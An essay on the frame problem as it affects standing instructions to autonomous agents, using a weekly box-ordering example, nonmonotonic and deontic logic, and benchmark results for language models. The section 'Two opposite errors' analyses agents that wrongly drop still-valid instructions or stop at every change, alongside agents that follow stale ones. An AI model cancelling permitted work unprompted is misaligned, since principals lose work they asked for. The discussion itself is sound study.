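# The frame problem for standing instructions given to autonomous agents

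## Standing instructions and the assumptions behind them

A standing instruction is one that an agent should follow repeatedly or continuously until it expires or someone withdraws it. Examples are "Water the plants on Mondays" and an order to a bank to pay the rent each month. The agent may be a person, an office or, increasingly, a computer program that acts for days or months without a human approving each step. The principal is the person or organisation that the agent acts for and that may give, change or withdraw its instructions.

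Every instruction relies on facts it leaves unstated, called background conditions. Someone who asks a neighbour to water the plants assumes that the plants will be alive but doesn't say so. Over a long enough time, some background conditions become false without anyone telling the agent. Finding out which ones, without checking everything, closely resembles the frame problem, which artificial intelligence researchers have argued about since 1969. The frame problem is how to represent or work out what stays the same when something changes, without checking everything.

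In an invented example, a manager tells a purchasing agent, "Every Friday, order enough boxes from supplier S to bring the warehouse to 500, spending at most £4,000." Each box costs £8. On a Friday with 180 boxes in stock, the agent orders 320 and pays £2,560. With none in stock, it would order 500 and spend the full £4,000.

A manager who makes the single request "order 320 boxes from S today" has just looked at the shelves, knows that the warehouse is in business and will see the delivery arrive. Whatever the request takes for granted is true or false when it is made, and the manager is as well placed as anyone to know which. With the weekly version, the manager looks once and the agent acts fifty-two times a year. The weekly instruction allows for changes in stock, because the agent counts it each time, and the spending limit guards against a jump in S's prices. Otherwise, the instruction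 assumes that conditions are the same as on the day the manager gave it.

For present purposes the background conditions fall into four kinds. (The sorting is a convenience and does not come from the literature on the frame problem.)

- **Feasibility conditions**: the agent can do the thing at all. S replaces its ordering site, and the steps that worked last week no longer place an order.
- **Purpose conditions**: doing it still serves the reason behind it. The company decides to close the warehouse at the end of the month. The agent can still fill it to 500, and there may be no point.
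- **Cost conditions**: the costs stay within what the principal accepted. The government puts a 25% import duty on boxes, and customs bills the company for it separately. The agent's £2,560 order now costs the company £3,200. An order at the limit costs £5,000, although the agent has kept to the £4,000 it was free to spend.
- **Authority conditions**: the person who gave the instruction may still give it. The manager leaves, and the orders continue on the word of someone with no further say in purchasing.

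Some background conditions can fail harmlessly. If roadworks close the warehouse's north gate, which S's lorries normally use, the driver takes the south gate and the order should go ahead as before. A background condition is an implicit precondition only if its failure means that the agent should no longer follow the instruction as given. The agent need not always stop when this happens. If S moves its ordering site, for example, the agent should usually learn the new one.

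The Prussian statesman Otto von Bismarck told a story that shows how far this can go. In a passage of his memoirs reprinted in Futility Closet's *Other Duties as Assigned* (2025), the Russian emperor notices a sentry in the middle of a lawn in St Petersburg and asks why he is there. The soldier says only that those are his orders. The men in the guard-room know only that a sentry has to stand there, winter and summer. Eventually an old servant recalls his father's explanation that the Empress Catherine once saw a snowdrop blooming unusually early on that spot and ordered that nobody pick it. The story is probably untrue. *Bismarck's Story of the Sentry*, a newspaper item of 1879, called it all but apocryphal, because people told a similar one in half a dozen countries. It is still a good illustration, because the purpose condition failed when the flower faded, yet the sentries went on carrying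 out the order correctly.

### The frame problem

The frame problem came out of an attempt to have a computer prove that a plan would work. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, described the world as a series of situations. Actions turn one situation into the next, and "fluents" are the facts that may differ between them. In their example, a caller has a phone book and a telephone, the other person is at home and listed in the book, and the plan is to look up the number and dial it. A program should be able to prove from these premises that the two end up in conversation, but it can't. The premises establish that the caller has a telephone before looking up the number, but they don't rule out that looking it up makes the telephone disappear or sends the other person out of the house.

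McCarthy and Hayes repaired the proof by adding a premise that the lookup doesn't change these facts, and admitted that the repair was ad hoc. Each action needs such a premise for each fluent it doesn't change, so *n* actions and *m* fluents may require *mn* premises. A small model with 50 actions and 200 fluents could need as many as 10,000. McCarthy's *The Frame Problem Today* (1987) defines the frame problem as how to avoid having to state all the fluents that don't change.

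These no-change premises are also less reliable than they seem. In *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*, Gryz (2013) considers a world of toy blocks and the seemingly indisputable premise that lifting block B off block A leaves the top of block C clear. Gryz points out that this premise is false in any set-up where removing B causes block D to land on C.

People rely on a rule of thumb called the common sense law of inertia, which is to assume that an action leaves a fact unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Logicians have formalized this rule well enough that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes the technical problem as more or less solved, though Gryz reports that many in the field found every solution deficient in some way.

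An agent with a standing instruction also relies on inertia. Each Friday it assumes that the warehouse, the supplier and the manager are much as they were the Friday before. In the telephone example, the question is what the caller's own action leaves unchanged. With a standing instruction, the changes that matter come from other people's actions, such as a board of directors closing the warehouse between Fridays, rather than from the agent's order for boxes. McCarthy and Hayes knew that many processes go on at the same time, and listed this among the open problems of their formalism.

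The assumption of inertia becomes less reliable as the number of steps grows. Suppose that the box order rests on 20 implicit preconditions, and that each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in any week, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 still hold after a week is 0.999^20, or about 98%, but after a year it is 0.999^1040, or about 35%. So an agent that assumes every Friday that nothing has changed since the previous Friday is nearly always right about that week, but by the end of the year it is probably acting on a false assumption.

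These numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to get, which is one of McCarthy and Hayes's objections to attaching a probability to every statement. The assumption of independence is also doubtful. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected to the law of inertia on the grounds that some events change many things at once; the encyclopedia's example is a bomb. In the purchasing agent's case, a takeover of the company could remove the manager, the warehouse and the contract with S in the same week.

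### The qualification problem

Even if an agent knows which facts still hold, it needs to know which of them an action depends on, and nobody can list them all. McCarthy called this the qualification problem, and his standard example is crossing a river in a rowboat. The boat needs oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. One could keep adding requirements until the rule for using a rowboat was almost impossible to apply, and people would still be able to think of more.

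McCarthy (1980), in *Missionaries and Cannibals*, illustrates the problem with a comic exchange about an old puzzle, which asks how six people can cross a river in a two-seat boat without some of them eating the others. The listener suggests walking upstream to a bridge, which the puzzle neither mentions nor excludes. When the puzzler rules out bridges, the listener proposes a helicopter. After hearing the intended solution, he objects that the boat might leak or have no oars, and then raises the possibility of a sea monster. McCarthy and Hayes raise the same problem with the telephone call. They list seven things that could spoil it, including a torn-out page and a mistake by the telephone company, and conclude that the "impossibility of naming every conceivable thing that may go wrong" is an important problem for the field.

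McCarthy proposed the rule that a boat can cross a river *unless something prevents it*, with the assumption that nothing does until some fact suggests otherwise. This kind of reasoning is called nonmonotonic because learning a new fact can overturn a conclusion that was justified before, which never happens in classical logic.

He cautioned that puzzles come with a convention that nothing exists beyond what the puzzle mentions or implies. The solver may therefore infer that there is no bridge, but someone who met the six travellers beside a real river would treat that as a hypothesis. The purchasing agent is in the same position as the person at the real river. On the first Friday, the manager's silence about the warehouse closing gives the agent some reason to think that no closure is expected, but by the fiftieth it gives hardly any.

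The manager could try to list the exceptions in advance, such as the warehouse closing, a new duty coming in, or the manager leaving. Like the rowboat's list, this one would never be complete, and it would have to include more kinds of exception. Leaks, oars and sea monsters all concern whether the crossing will succeed, so they are what this report calls feasibility conditions. The puzzle leaves out whether the travellers still want to reach the other side and who sent them there.

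### The relevance problem

Daniel Dennett used the name "frame problem" for a wider problem than McCarthy and Hayes had meant, and apologised to them for doing so. He asks how a thinking creature brings the right piece of knowledge to bear at the right moment, given how much it knows. In *Cognitive Wheels*, he illustrates the problem with a story about three robots.

The first robot, R1, learns that its spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb, so it pulls the wagon out. R1 knew that the bomb was also on the wagon, but did not infer that pulling the wagon out would bring the bomb too. The designers then build R1D1, which works out the side effects of its plans before acting. The bomb goes off just after R1D1 proves that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. Their last model, R2D1, sorts consequences into relevant and irrelevant ones so that it can ignore the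 irrelevant ones. The bomb goes off while R2D1 is still outside the room, adding thousands of items to the list of things to ignore.

R2D1's mistake is the most instructive, because testing each fact for relevance still means checking every fact. Dennett wants a system that ignores most of what it knows and chooses well which facts to use, without examining them all.

Fodor doubted that any computational account could deliver this. He described the frame problem as "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking", which Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, call the loosest and grandest reinterpretation of all. His underlying argument, which is more definite than the slogan, is that no fact can be ruled out in advance as irrelevant to the consequences of an action. Relevance also shifts with the task. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,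 a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard. The relevant result is that it can now fill the cup if it is making tea, but that part of the shelf is now bare if it is cleaning the cupboard.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that computers are very good at searching, but says that how a system would work out what to look for remains a mystery. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but only after it has been given those terms.

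The box order has the same difficulty. Suppose the agent can read the company's email, and in one message out of ten thousand the landlord tells the finance director that the lease on Unit 4 ends in June and will not be renewed. The message does not mention boxes or supplier S. The agent could find it instantly by searching for "lease", but it has no particular reason to think about leases while it is buying boxes. It may even have read the message last Tuesday during another job. It would then be in R1's position, with the decisive fact in memory but nothing to connect that fact to the plan.

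Most current agents run on language models, which do not store what they know about the world as a list of logical sentences, so the 1969 version of the problem hardly arises for them, though the wider versions may. *ProRAC* (2025) relates language models' errors in reasoning about actions to the frame and qualification problems, and to the difficulty of tracing indirect effects. Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, found that several commercial models did well at choosing a route to a library and saying which facts about the city mattered. But the prompt supplied the ten facts, which ranged from an apartment building about to collapse to mimosa in bloom, and sorting a short list is much easier than thinking of the lease unprompted. Newer models have overtaken the ones in both studies, so neither study is much of a guide to what agents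 can do now.

### Where instructions differ from actions

A failed action is usually obvious because, for example, the line is dead or the boat fills with water. Dennett says that a robot that prepares midnight snacks should at least be surprised to find that somebody has glued the beer glass to the shelf.

An agent can carry out an instruction that has lost its purpose without anything unexpected happening. On the Friday after the company decides to close the warehouse, the agent counts 180 boxes, orders 320, pays £2,560 and receives a confirmation. The delivery arrives on Monday and brings the stock to 500. The run meets every criterion in the instruction, but all of the money is wasted if nobody needs the boxes.

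Of the four failures in the example, only the change of ordering site is likely to produce an error message, and even that could go unnoticed if the old page kept accepting orders that nobody at S reads. The duty appears on a bill that goes to the finance department. The manager's departure leaves no trace in the ordering process. Dennett suspects that people stay out of trouble less by planning well than by remembering cautionary tales and making frequent progress checks. Progress checks are a good defence against failed actions, but the box order would pass them every week.

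Another difference partly makes up for this one. Whether the closure ends the box order depends on what the company wants, not on a physical fact like whether a boat will float. The company may want boxes more than ever, to pack up the stock for the move. The agent can't settle this by learning more about the building, but it can ask someone.

### Two opposite errors

An instruction is stale when it is formally still in force but one of its implicit preconditions has failed. An agent can err by continuing to follow a stale instruction, as the sentries did, or by dropping an instruction that still applies. The agent makes the second error if it reads about the closure and cancels the Friday order, leaving the removal crew with nothing to pack with.

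With a fixed amount of information, an agent that guards against one of these errors tends to make the other more often. If it never questions an instruction, it will never wrongly drop one, but it will also follow every outdated one to the end. If it stops at every sign of change, it will be useless, because something has always changed. The agent can reduce both errors by learning more about the closure or about what the company wants done.

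The errors also tend to come to light at different speeds. A company that has run out of boxes will complain within days, while one that is stacking them in a building it means to leave may take much longer to notice. A principal who judges the agent by complaints will therefore hear mostly about dropped orders and will push it towards persistence. (There are exceptions. If an agent stops making nightly backups, nobody may find out until a disk fails.)

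Persistence has its defenders. Bismarck granted that people laugh at stories like the one about the sentry, but he took them as a sign of the steadfastness on which Russia's strength depended. He had a point, since an army whose sentries left whenever they could no longer see the reason for their orders would lose some posts it needed to hold.

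## Instructions as default rules with exceptions

The manager's instruction works like a rule, "every Friday, order boxes", with exceptions that nobody has listed. Classical logic handles such rules badly, and by the late 1970s researchers were building logics that handle them better. Two of these, default logic and circumscription, can represent the box order. They give the same result once the agent learns that the warehouse is closing, but differ in what the agent believes before then.

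### Monotonic and nonmonotonic inference

Classical logic is monotonic, which means that if φ follows from a set of premises Σ, it still follows when more premises are added. This suits mathematics, where a new theorem never undoes an old one, but not instructions.

Suppose the agent's rule is Friday → Order, where "Order" is short for "the agent should place the order today". The agent then learns that the warehouse is closing, and that a closure calls off the order (Closing → ¬Order). It can now prove both Order and ¬Order, and in classical logic a contradiction proves everything. The manager could avoid this by writing the exceptions into the rule:

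Friday ∧ ¬Closing ∧ ¬NewDuty ∧ ¬ManagerGone → Order

Now the agent can't order any boxes until it has proved that the warehouse isn't closing, that there is no new duty and that the manager hasn't left. Because of the qualification problem, the list of exceptions would still be incomplete.

A nonmonotonic logic lets the agent conclude *Order* from *Friday* and withdraw that conclusion later. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001), logicians still commonly want to keep a weaker form of monotony, called cautious monotony: if the premises support both φ and ψ, then adding φ to the premises doesn't remove ψ. For example, if an agent already expects supplier S to be open on Friday and has decided to order, it shouldn't change that decision just because S confirms that it is open.

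### The box order in default logic

Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, treated default conclusions as beliefs that later observations may change or overturn. A default rule has three parts:

prerequisite : justification / conclusion

If an agent believes the prerequisite, and the justification is consistent with everything else it believes, it may believe the conclusion. The agent needs no evidence for the justification, only an absence of evidence against it. The box order becomes

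Friday : ¬Abnormal / Order

where "Abnormal" means that something about today suspends the instruction. A separate fact, Closing → Abnormal, records that a closure counts as an exception. Because the exceptions sit outside the rule, someone can add another, such as ManagerGone → Abnormal, without rewriting the instruction.

What follows from the facts and defaults depends on their extensions. An extension is, roughly, a set of beliefs that a reasoner could settle on. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, give three conditions for one:

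- It contains all the facts.
- It contains everything that follows from its members by classical logic.
- It is faithful to the defaults. If it contains a default's prerequisite and doesn't contain the negation of the justification, it contains the conclusion.

They add that an extension must be a minimal set of this kind. Taken literally, this definition is slightly too weak, because it allows a set in which the agent believes Abnormal for no reason. (The default doesn't apply in that set, and removing Abnormal would break the third condition, so the set counts as minimal.) Reiter's full definition excludes such sets, and the slides *Reiter’s logic for default reasoning* give an equivalent test that begins with a guessed set E. Starting from the facts, the test repeatedly adds classical consequences and the conclusion of any default whose prerequisite has already been derived and whose justification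 E doesn't contradict. E is an extension if this process produces exactly E.

Before the news, the agent's facts are Friday and Closing → Abnormal. One guess is that E consists of these two facts, Order, and whatever follows from them. Friday is there from the start and E doesn't contain Abnormal, so the default applies and adds Order. The process ends with E, so the guess was right. If a guess includes Abnormal, the default doesn't apply and the process produces only the facts and their consequences, which don't include Abnormal, so the guess fails. The first set is the only extension, so the agent should order.

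The agent then learns that the warehouse is closing, which adds Closing to the facts. Closing and Closing → Abnormal together imply Abnormal, so the default can't apply, whatever set one guesses. The only extension now contains just the three facts and their consequences, so it no longer includes Order.

¬Order isn't in it either. The agent no longer has a reason to order, but nothing forbids it from ordering, which is the right result for a company that may want boxes for the move. If the closure should forbid ordering, someone has to add Closing → ¬Order.

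### The box order in circumscription

McCarthy's circumscription works by assuming that as few things as possible are abnormal. McCarthy (1984), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, found that a single abnormality predicate seemed to cover the default rules he wanted to express. For each day *t*, the box order is now a pair of ordinary classical sentences:

Friday(*t*) ∧ ¬Abnormal(*t*) → Order(*t*)

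Closing(*t*) → Abnormal(*t*)

The nonmonotonic part is an extra axiom. Let A(P) stand for all the sentences so far, P for the predicates that may vary, and E(P, *x*) for the formula to minimise, which here is Abnormal. The axiom is

A(P) ∧ ∀P′ [A(P′) ∧ ∀*x* (E(P′, *x*) → E(P, *x*)) → ∀*x* (E(P′, *x*) ↔ E(P, *x*))]

In words, the sentences hold, and no other way of making them hold leaves strictly fewer things abnormal.

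For a single Friday, before the agent has heard anything about a closure, there are five combinations that satisfy the two sentences:

| Closing | Abnormal | Order |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | yes |
| no | yes | yes |
| no | yes | no |
| yes | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | no |

Only the top row has no abnormality. If all three columns may vary, minimising abnormality selects that row and the agent concludes Order. Once the agent learns about the closure, only the bottom two rows remain. They are equally abnormal, and Order is true in one and false in the other, so the agent concludes neither Order nor ¬Order, just as in default logic.

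The top row also has a "no" under Closing, though, so before the news the agent has concluded that the warehouse isn't closing, only because a closure would be abnormal. Holding Closing fixed prevents this, since minimisation then compares only rows with the same entry in that column. But the bottom two rows then count as minimal as well, and the agent can't conclude Order until it has ruled out a closure by some other means. The default-logic version has neither problem, because its extension contains Order but neither Closing nor ¬Closing. McCarthy had to make the same kind of choice with birds. If minimisation may also vary what counts as a bird, a penguin, an ostrich or a canary, it removes all abnormality by removing all the birds.

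The difference between being told something and assuming it by default matters when other people rely on what the agent believes. An agent that tells a colleague "the warehouse is staying open" only because nobody has told it otherwise is presenting an assumption as new information.

McCarthy also split abnormality into aspects, since everything is abnormal in some way and a bird that can't fly may otherwise be normal. Instructions can be treated the same way. When S moves its ordering site, Friday becomes abnormal in *how* the agent orders but not in *whether* it orders. The closure makes Friday abnormal in whether it orders. If there were only one kind of abnormality, the new website would cancel the order too.

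A default can be a claim about frequency, such as "most Fridays are normal", but McCarthy lists several other uses. One is a policy, such as "the meeting will be on Wednesday unless another decision is explicitly made". Another is a convention about what people have to mention. If a customer orders a bird cage and the builder leaves off the top, the customer needn't pay, even though he never said that his bird could fly, but he should have said so if the bird was a penguin. The box order uses both the policy and the convention, but the agent can infer less from the manager's silence each week, so it ends up relying on the policy alone.

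### The Yale shooting problem

Hanks and McDermott showed that minimising abnormality doesn't solve the frame problem, using an example now known as the Yale shooting problem. Logicians had hoped it would because, if a change counts as abnormal, minimising abnormality should mean that things stay as they are unless something changes them.

A person is alive in situation S0. Someone loads a gun, which leads to S1, waits, which leads to S2, and shoots, which leads to S3. There are four axioms:

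1. The person is alive in S0.
2. After loading, the gun is loaded.
3. Shooting with a loaded gun leaves the person dead, and is abnormal with respect to their being alive.
4. Any fact that holds before an event still holds after it, unless the fact is abnormal with respect to that event.

No axiom mentions any effect of waiting, so the gun should stay loaded and the person should die. But two histories are minimal:

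| History | S1, after loading | S2, after waiting | S3, after shooting | The one abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | alive, loaded | alive, loaded | dead, loaded | The shot ends the person's being alive |
| Odd | alive, loaded | alive, unloaded | alive, unloaded | The wait ends the gun's being loaded |

The odd history comes from working backwards. If the person survives, then by axiom 3 the gun can't have been loaded in S2. But it was loaded in S1, so by axiom 4 its being loaded must have been abnormal with respect to the wait. This history therefore has one abnormality, as does the expected one. The two abnormalities are different, and every history has at least one, so both histories are minimal. The agent can conclude only what they have in common, which for S3 is that the person is alive or dead. Hanks and McDermott got the same two histories in Reiter's logic, using defaults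 that assume each fact is not abnormal, and reported the same result for McDermott's own nonmonotonic logic.

The same thing can happen to the box order. Suppose the board decides on Monday to close the warehouse and nobody reverses the decision. In the sensible history, the decision still stands on Friday, so Friday is abnormal and the agent has no reason to order. In another history, the decision lapses on Wednesday for no reason, which is abnormal, but Friday is normal and the order goes out. Each history has one abnormality, so plain circumscription can't rule out the second, even though the agent knows about the board's decision.

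Yoav Shoham proposed preferring the histories in which abnormality comes as late as possible, and in these the victim dies, as expected. Hanks and McDermott accepted that this captures the simple idea that facts persist, but pointed out that if several years had passed before the shot, it would be reasonable to assume that the gun was no longer loaded. This caveat is awkward for standing instructions, some of which run for years. McCarthy's *Notes on "Temporal Reasoning and Default Logics"* (1986) suggest part of an answer. Night normally lasts until dawn, and his intuition was that it is better to include that known ending in the default than to treat dawn as an abnormality.

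Hanks and McDermott's deeper complaint was that the preference for late abnormalities alone determines the conclusions. They wrote that the axioms of circumscription usually end up as "hopefully harmless decorations to the actual theory".

A later repair does without minimisation. In 1991 Reiter proposed what are now called successor-state axioms, which give, for each fact, everything that can make it true or false:

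Loaded after action *a* ↔ *a* is loading, or Loaded before and *a* is not unloading

Alive after action *a* ↔ Alive before, and not (*a* is shooting and Loaded before)

Loading makes the gun loaded in S1. Waiting doesn't unload it, so it is still loaded in S2. The shot therefore kills the person, and the odd history contradicts the axioms. This argument uses only classical, monotonic logic. Causal theories reach the same result by distinguishing what is true from what has a cause, and requiring every change to have a cause. Since nothing causes the gun to become unloaded, it stays loaded.

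Deducing non-change by ordinary logic requires a complete list of causes. *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus* (Schubert, 1990), which takes this approach, limits it to "worlds with fully specified actions". A warehouse isn't in such a world. Suppose the agent's axiom is that the warehouse is closing if and only if the board has just decided to close it, or it was already closing and the board hasn't reversed the decision. If the landlord ends the lease, the agent can still prove that the warehouse is staying open, because the axiom doesn't cover landlords. With a default rule, the agent would only assume this, and the assumption would be open to correction.

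### When defaults conflict

Suppose that the manager adds a second instruction: "On the Friday before a public holiday, don't order." In their simplest form, where each default's justification is the same as its conclusion, the two instructions are

Friday : Order / Order

Friday ∧ Holiday : ¬Order / ¬Order

On the Friday before a holiday, the default theory has two extensions, one containing Order and the other ¬Order, because applying either default blocks the other. A sceptical reasoner accepts only what is in every extension, so it concludes nothing about ordering. A credulous reasoner treats both conclusions as permissible, so neither approach tells the agent whether to order.

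A human buyer would have no doubt that the holiday instruction should win. It is more specific, because every Friday before a holiday is a Friday, but not every Friday comes before a holiday. This preference for the more specific rule is called the specificity principle. It also lets us conclude that a penguin doesn't fly, even though birds normally do. Poole (1985) formalized the principle in *On the Comparison of Theories*. His account has people use general knowledge when no more specific knowledge applies. In McCarthy's system, someone has to add the preference by hand, with an axiom such as Holiday → Abnormal that cancels the general rule.

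Specificity only helps when one rule covers a special case of the other. Richard Nixon is the standard example of a conflict it can't settle. He was a Quaker and a Republican, and Quakers are normally pacifists while Republicans normally aren't. Such conflicts are common in offices. Suppose the finance director bans all purchases over £2,000 this month, and the Friday order of boxes comes to £2,560. Neither rule is a special case of the other, because some Friday orders are below the limit and many purchases above it aren't Friday orders.

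Lawyers have further principles for this. A higher-ranking law beats a lower one, and a later law beats an earlier one. The director's ban wins by rank. But if the manager confirms the box order the day after the ban, the order wins by date, and someone has to decide which principle matters more. A logic can apply a ranking of the principles consistently, but the organisation has to supply that ranking.

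Arguments that chain several defaults together can be compared by the weakest-link principle, which ranks each argument by its weakest default, or by the last-link principle, which ranks it by the default that yields the final conclusion. The same set of rules can lead to different conclusions depending on which principle is used.

### Who supplies the exceptions

The logic blocks the order only because it includes the line Closing → Abnormal. Without that line, the facts are Friday and Closing. Nothing implies Abnormal, so the default applies and Order is in the extension. Through valid reasoning, the agent concludes that it should order 320 boxes to fill a warehouse it believes is closing.

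So the deleted line contained all the knowledge about warehouses. Default rules still improve on the classical list of exceptions, because the agent can act even when the list is incomplete, and because an exception takes effect as soon as someone adds it. But someone has to add it, and the landlord's email about Unit 4 would require at least two more lines, one to connect Unit 4 with the warehouse and another to connect the end of a lease with a closure.

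In the 1980s a small group of researchers inspired by a proposal from Patrick Hayes tried to write down most of common sense in this way. McDermott (1987), who had been an enthusiast for the project, reported "with special pain" that his conclusions about its progress were mostly negative.

Language models have changed the situation because they have absorbed a great deal of common sense without anyone writing it down as axioms. This doesn't establish that they can use it as exceptions to a rule. Most recent tests measure whether a model draws the right conclusion when the rules and exceptions are stated, which the logics already do well.

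### How well language models reason with defaults

Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 models on 20 standard patterns from the logic literature, including the penguin and Nixon cases. A typical question was whether one can reasonably infer that David has a tail from "Dogs have a tail" and "David is a dog". Matching versions used made-up kinds such as "zarpies", so that models couldn't rely on information about dogs. The best model, Claude 3 Opus, was right 96.5% of the time on the uncontroversial patterns.

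Among models that had scored above 75%, asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy by 11 points on average, partly because models began to treat "adults have driving licences" as a claim about all adults. An agent that made the same mistake would read "order every Friday" as having no exceptions. However, this result shows the effect of a prompt on old models, not how newer models trained to reason at length would perform.

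Tests of this kind have become so easy that they no longer separate stronger models from weaker ones. Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026), in *ArgGYM*, found that twelve model set-ups all scored between 81.7% and 85.5% on an older benchmark, but between 1.3% and 39.3% on the new one they built. The new benchmark has 1,440 symbolic problems in which arguments attack and defend one another, and a program computes the correct answers. In some tasks the model must work out which conclusions survive, in others which conclusions change after an update, and in others how to alter the rules to produce a given result.

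Of the 18 models tested, Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, with 82.4% of problems completely right. It scored 92.9% on problems that used the last-link principle and 71.8% on those that used the weakest-link principle. The two sets contained different problems, so the principle may not explain the whole gap. Its weakest task was finding where the support for a failed conclusion breaks down and which arguments are responsible. It scored 93.6% on that task with partial credit, but only 57.5% of its answers were completely right. The test included no Claude models and none of OpenAI's proprietary ones, so it doesn't establish how good the best models are.

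Unlike a one-off problem, a standing instruction poses the difficulty that the agent already holds the conclusion when the exception arrives. Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) tested this in *DERELAB* with 900 conversations about invented things with invented names. Each turn adds one fact and asks whether a conclusion still holds. In the default-reasoning conversations, a follow-up question asks whether the new fact strengthened the conclusion, weakened it or made no difference.

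Nearly all the models were better at accepting support for their earlier answers than at retracting them. In the default-reasoning conversations, GPT-5.1 correctly revised its answer only 3.5% of the time when a new fact defeated a conclusion it had accepted. GPT-5-mini's results are more worrying because it recognised 95.4% of the defeating facts as weakening the conclusion, but gave the right answer about the conclusion only 20.3% of the time. In the warehouse, an agent that did this would note that the closure counts against the order and then place the order anyway.

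Extended reasoning seems to help. For Qwen3-32B, the gap in accuracy between supporting and defeating facts was 67 points without it and less than one point with it. But GPT-5-mini had the problem despite being a reasoning model, and Gemma-4-31B had a gap of only 9 points without extended reasoning. Newer models have overtaken all of these, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. Testing whether agents act on the exceptions they notice is still worthwhile.

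Another option is to give this part of the work to a solver. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, Ishay and Lee (2026) had a language model translate a problem into answer set programming, a nonmonotonic programming language, and used a solver for the inference. The solver's feedback also lets the model correct its translation. A solver doesn't rely on its previous answer, so it stops concluding Order once Closing → Abnormal is in the program, though the model still has to come up with that rule.

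A few researchers have begun to test whether models can write such lines. Batzoglou (2026), in *ABD*, gave eleven models 600 problems, each with a default rule and several small worlds of 9 to 12 objects, some of which break the rule. The model has to write one formula that defines which objects are abnormal, so that the rule holds for all the rest. A model could always succeed by declaring everything abnormal, which is the logical equivalent of an agent that stops at every sign of change, so Batzoglou also counted unnecessary exceptions. (*DeFAb* (2026) guards against a related fault by accepting a proposed exception only if it leaves the theory's other conclusions intact.)

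Claude Opus 4.6 wrote formulas that worked in every world it had seen for 98.8% of the problems, but in new worlds of the same kind, its formulas worked for 62.2%. GPT-5.4 fell from 85.2% to 24.8%. It declared fewer unnecessary exceptions than any other model, but its formulas were more than four times as long as Opus's and seem to have been patched together to fit the worlds it had seen. Grok 4.1 Fast fell less, from 95.2% to 82.2%. So these models could usually find an exception that fit the cases they had seen, but were much less reliable at finding one that also worked in new cases.

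Even this is easier than the purchasing agent's task. Each of Batzoglou's problems contains objects that visibly break the rule, so the model has evidence that there is an exception to find. On the Friday after the board's decision, the boxes arrive on time and the agent sees no sign of an exception.

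## Exceptions, outweighed instructions and violations

In the rules above, "Order" was short for "the agent should place the order today". The "should" matters because if the agent doesn't order boxes on a Friday, the instruction may still have been good and the agent at fault. By contrast, when a bird turns out not to fly, the belief that it flies was wrong, and a reasoner drops it.

There may also be no fault at all. Suppose that a Friday passes without an order. Any of these four things may have happened:

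| Case | What happened | Next Friday | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not covered | Monday is a public holiday, and the manager has said not to order before holidays | Order as usual | Nothing owed |
| Outweighed | A pipe burst, and the agent spent the box money on pumps to save the stock | Order as usual | A duty to tell the manager and make up the missing boxes |
| Ended | The warehouse closed for good on Wednesday | No order | A need for new orders, for example about the 180 boxes still inside |
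| Broken | The agent had no reason not to order, and didn't | Order as usual | A fault, and a duty to report and repair it |

The purchasing records look the same in every case, but confusing the cases leads to mistakes. An agent that treats the burst pipe like a holiday closure won't tell anyone that the warehouse is 320 boxes short. If it treats the closure like a burst pipe, it will try to replace the missing boxes for an empty building.

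### Obligations and exceptions

Deontic logic deals with notions such as "obligatory", "permitted" and "forbidden" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Deontic Logic*, 2006). Its basic symbol is O, and O*p* means that *p* ought to be the case. The proposition *p* is forbidden if O¬*p* holds, and permitted if it doesn't.

Let *b* mean that the agent places the box order. O*b* and ¬*b* can both be true, and when they are, the agent has violated the instruction. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, holds that norms differ from other constraints because violating a norm leads to an illegal state of affairs but not to a contradiction.

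A default rule about what the agent *does* would leave no room for violations. Suppose the rule were

Friday ∧ ¬Abnormal → *b*

If it is Friday and the agent doesn't order, Abnormal follows in classical logic. Every missed order would then prove an exception, and the agent could never be at fault. Putting O in front of *b* solves this, because ¬*b* no longer implies Abnormal. But adding the rule ¬*b* → Abnormal brings the problem back by treating every breach as an exception. The instruction would then bind the agent only on Fridays when it ordered anyway.

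So there has to be some way to tell exceptions from violations. Van der Torre and Tan (2013), in *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations*, discuss the problem with some rules about holiday cottages:

1. There should be no fence around the cottage.
2. If the cottage is next to a cliff, there should be a white fence.
3. If there is a fence, it should be white.

Suppose an inspector finds a white fence. If there is a cliff, rule 2 cancels rule 1 and the owner has done nothing wrong. If there is no cliff, the owner has broken rule 1, and the white paint only makes the breach less serious. Van der Torre and Tan count an unmet obligation as a violation unless a more specific obligation overrides it.

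Their logic ranks possible worlds by how normal they are and by how good they are. It also separates what the owner decides, such as whether to build a fence, from what the owner can't control, such as whether there is a cliff. Roughly, there is a violation if a better world was available that was at least as normal and had the same uncontrollable facts. A fence is therefore a violation if there is no cliff, because having no fence would have been better, but not if there is a cliff, because having no fence would then have been worse.

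Van der Torre and Tan presume a violation because they want criminals to have few opportunities to pass off their crimes as exceptions. Taken literally, this is too strict for the purchasing agent, since it recognises only exceptions that somebody has already written as a rule. An agent that declined to fill a closing warehouse would be in breach until someone issued a rule about closures. It is still reasonable to expect an agent that departs from an instruction to name the circumstance that justifies it, and this should be something other than its own failure to act. (The line isn't always clean. If the agent lets its account with supplier S lapse, S's refusal to take the order looks like an outside circumstance.)

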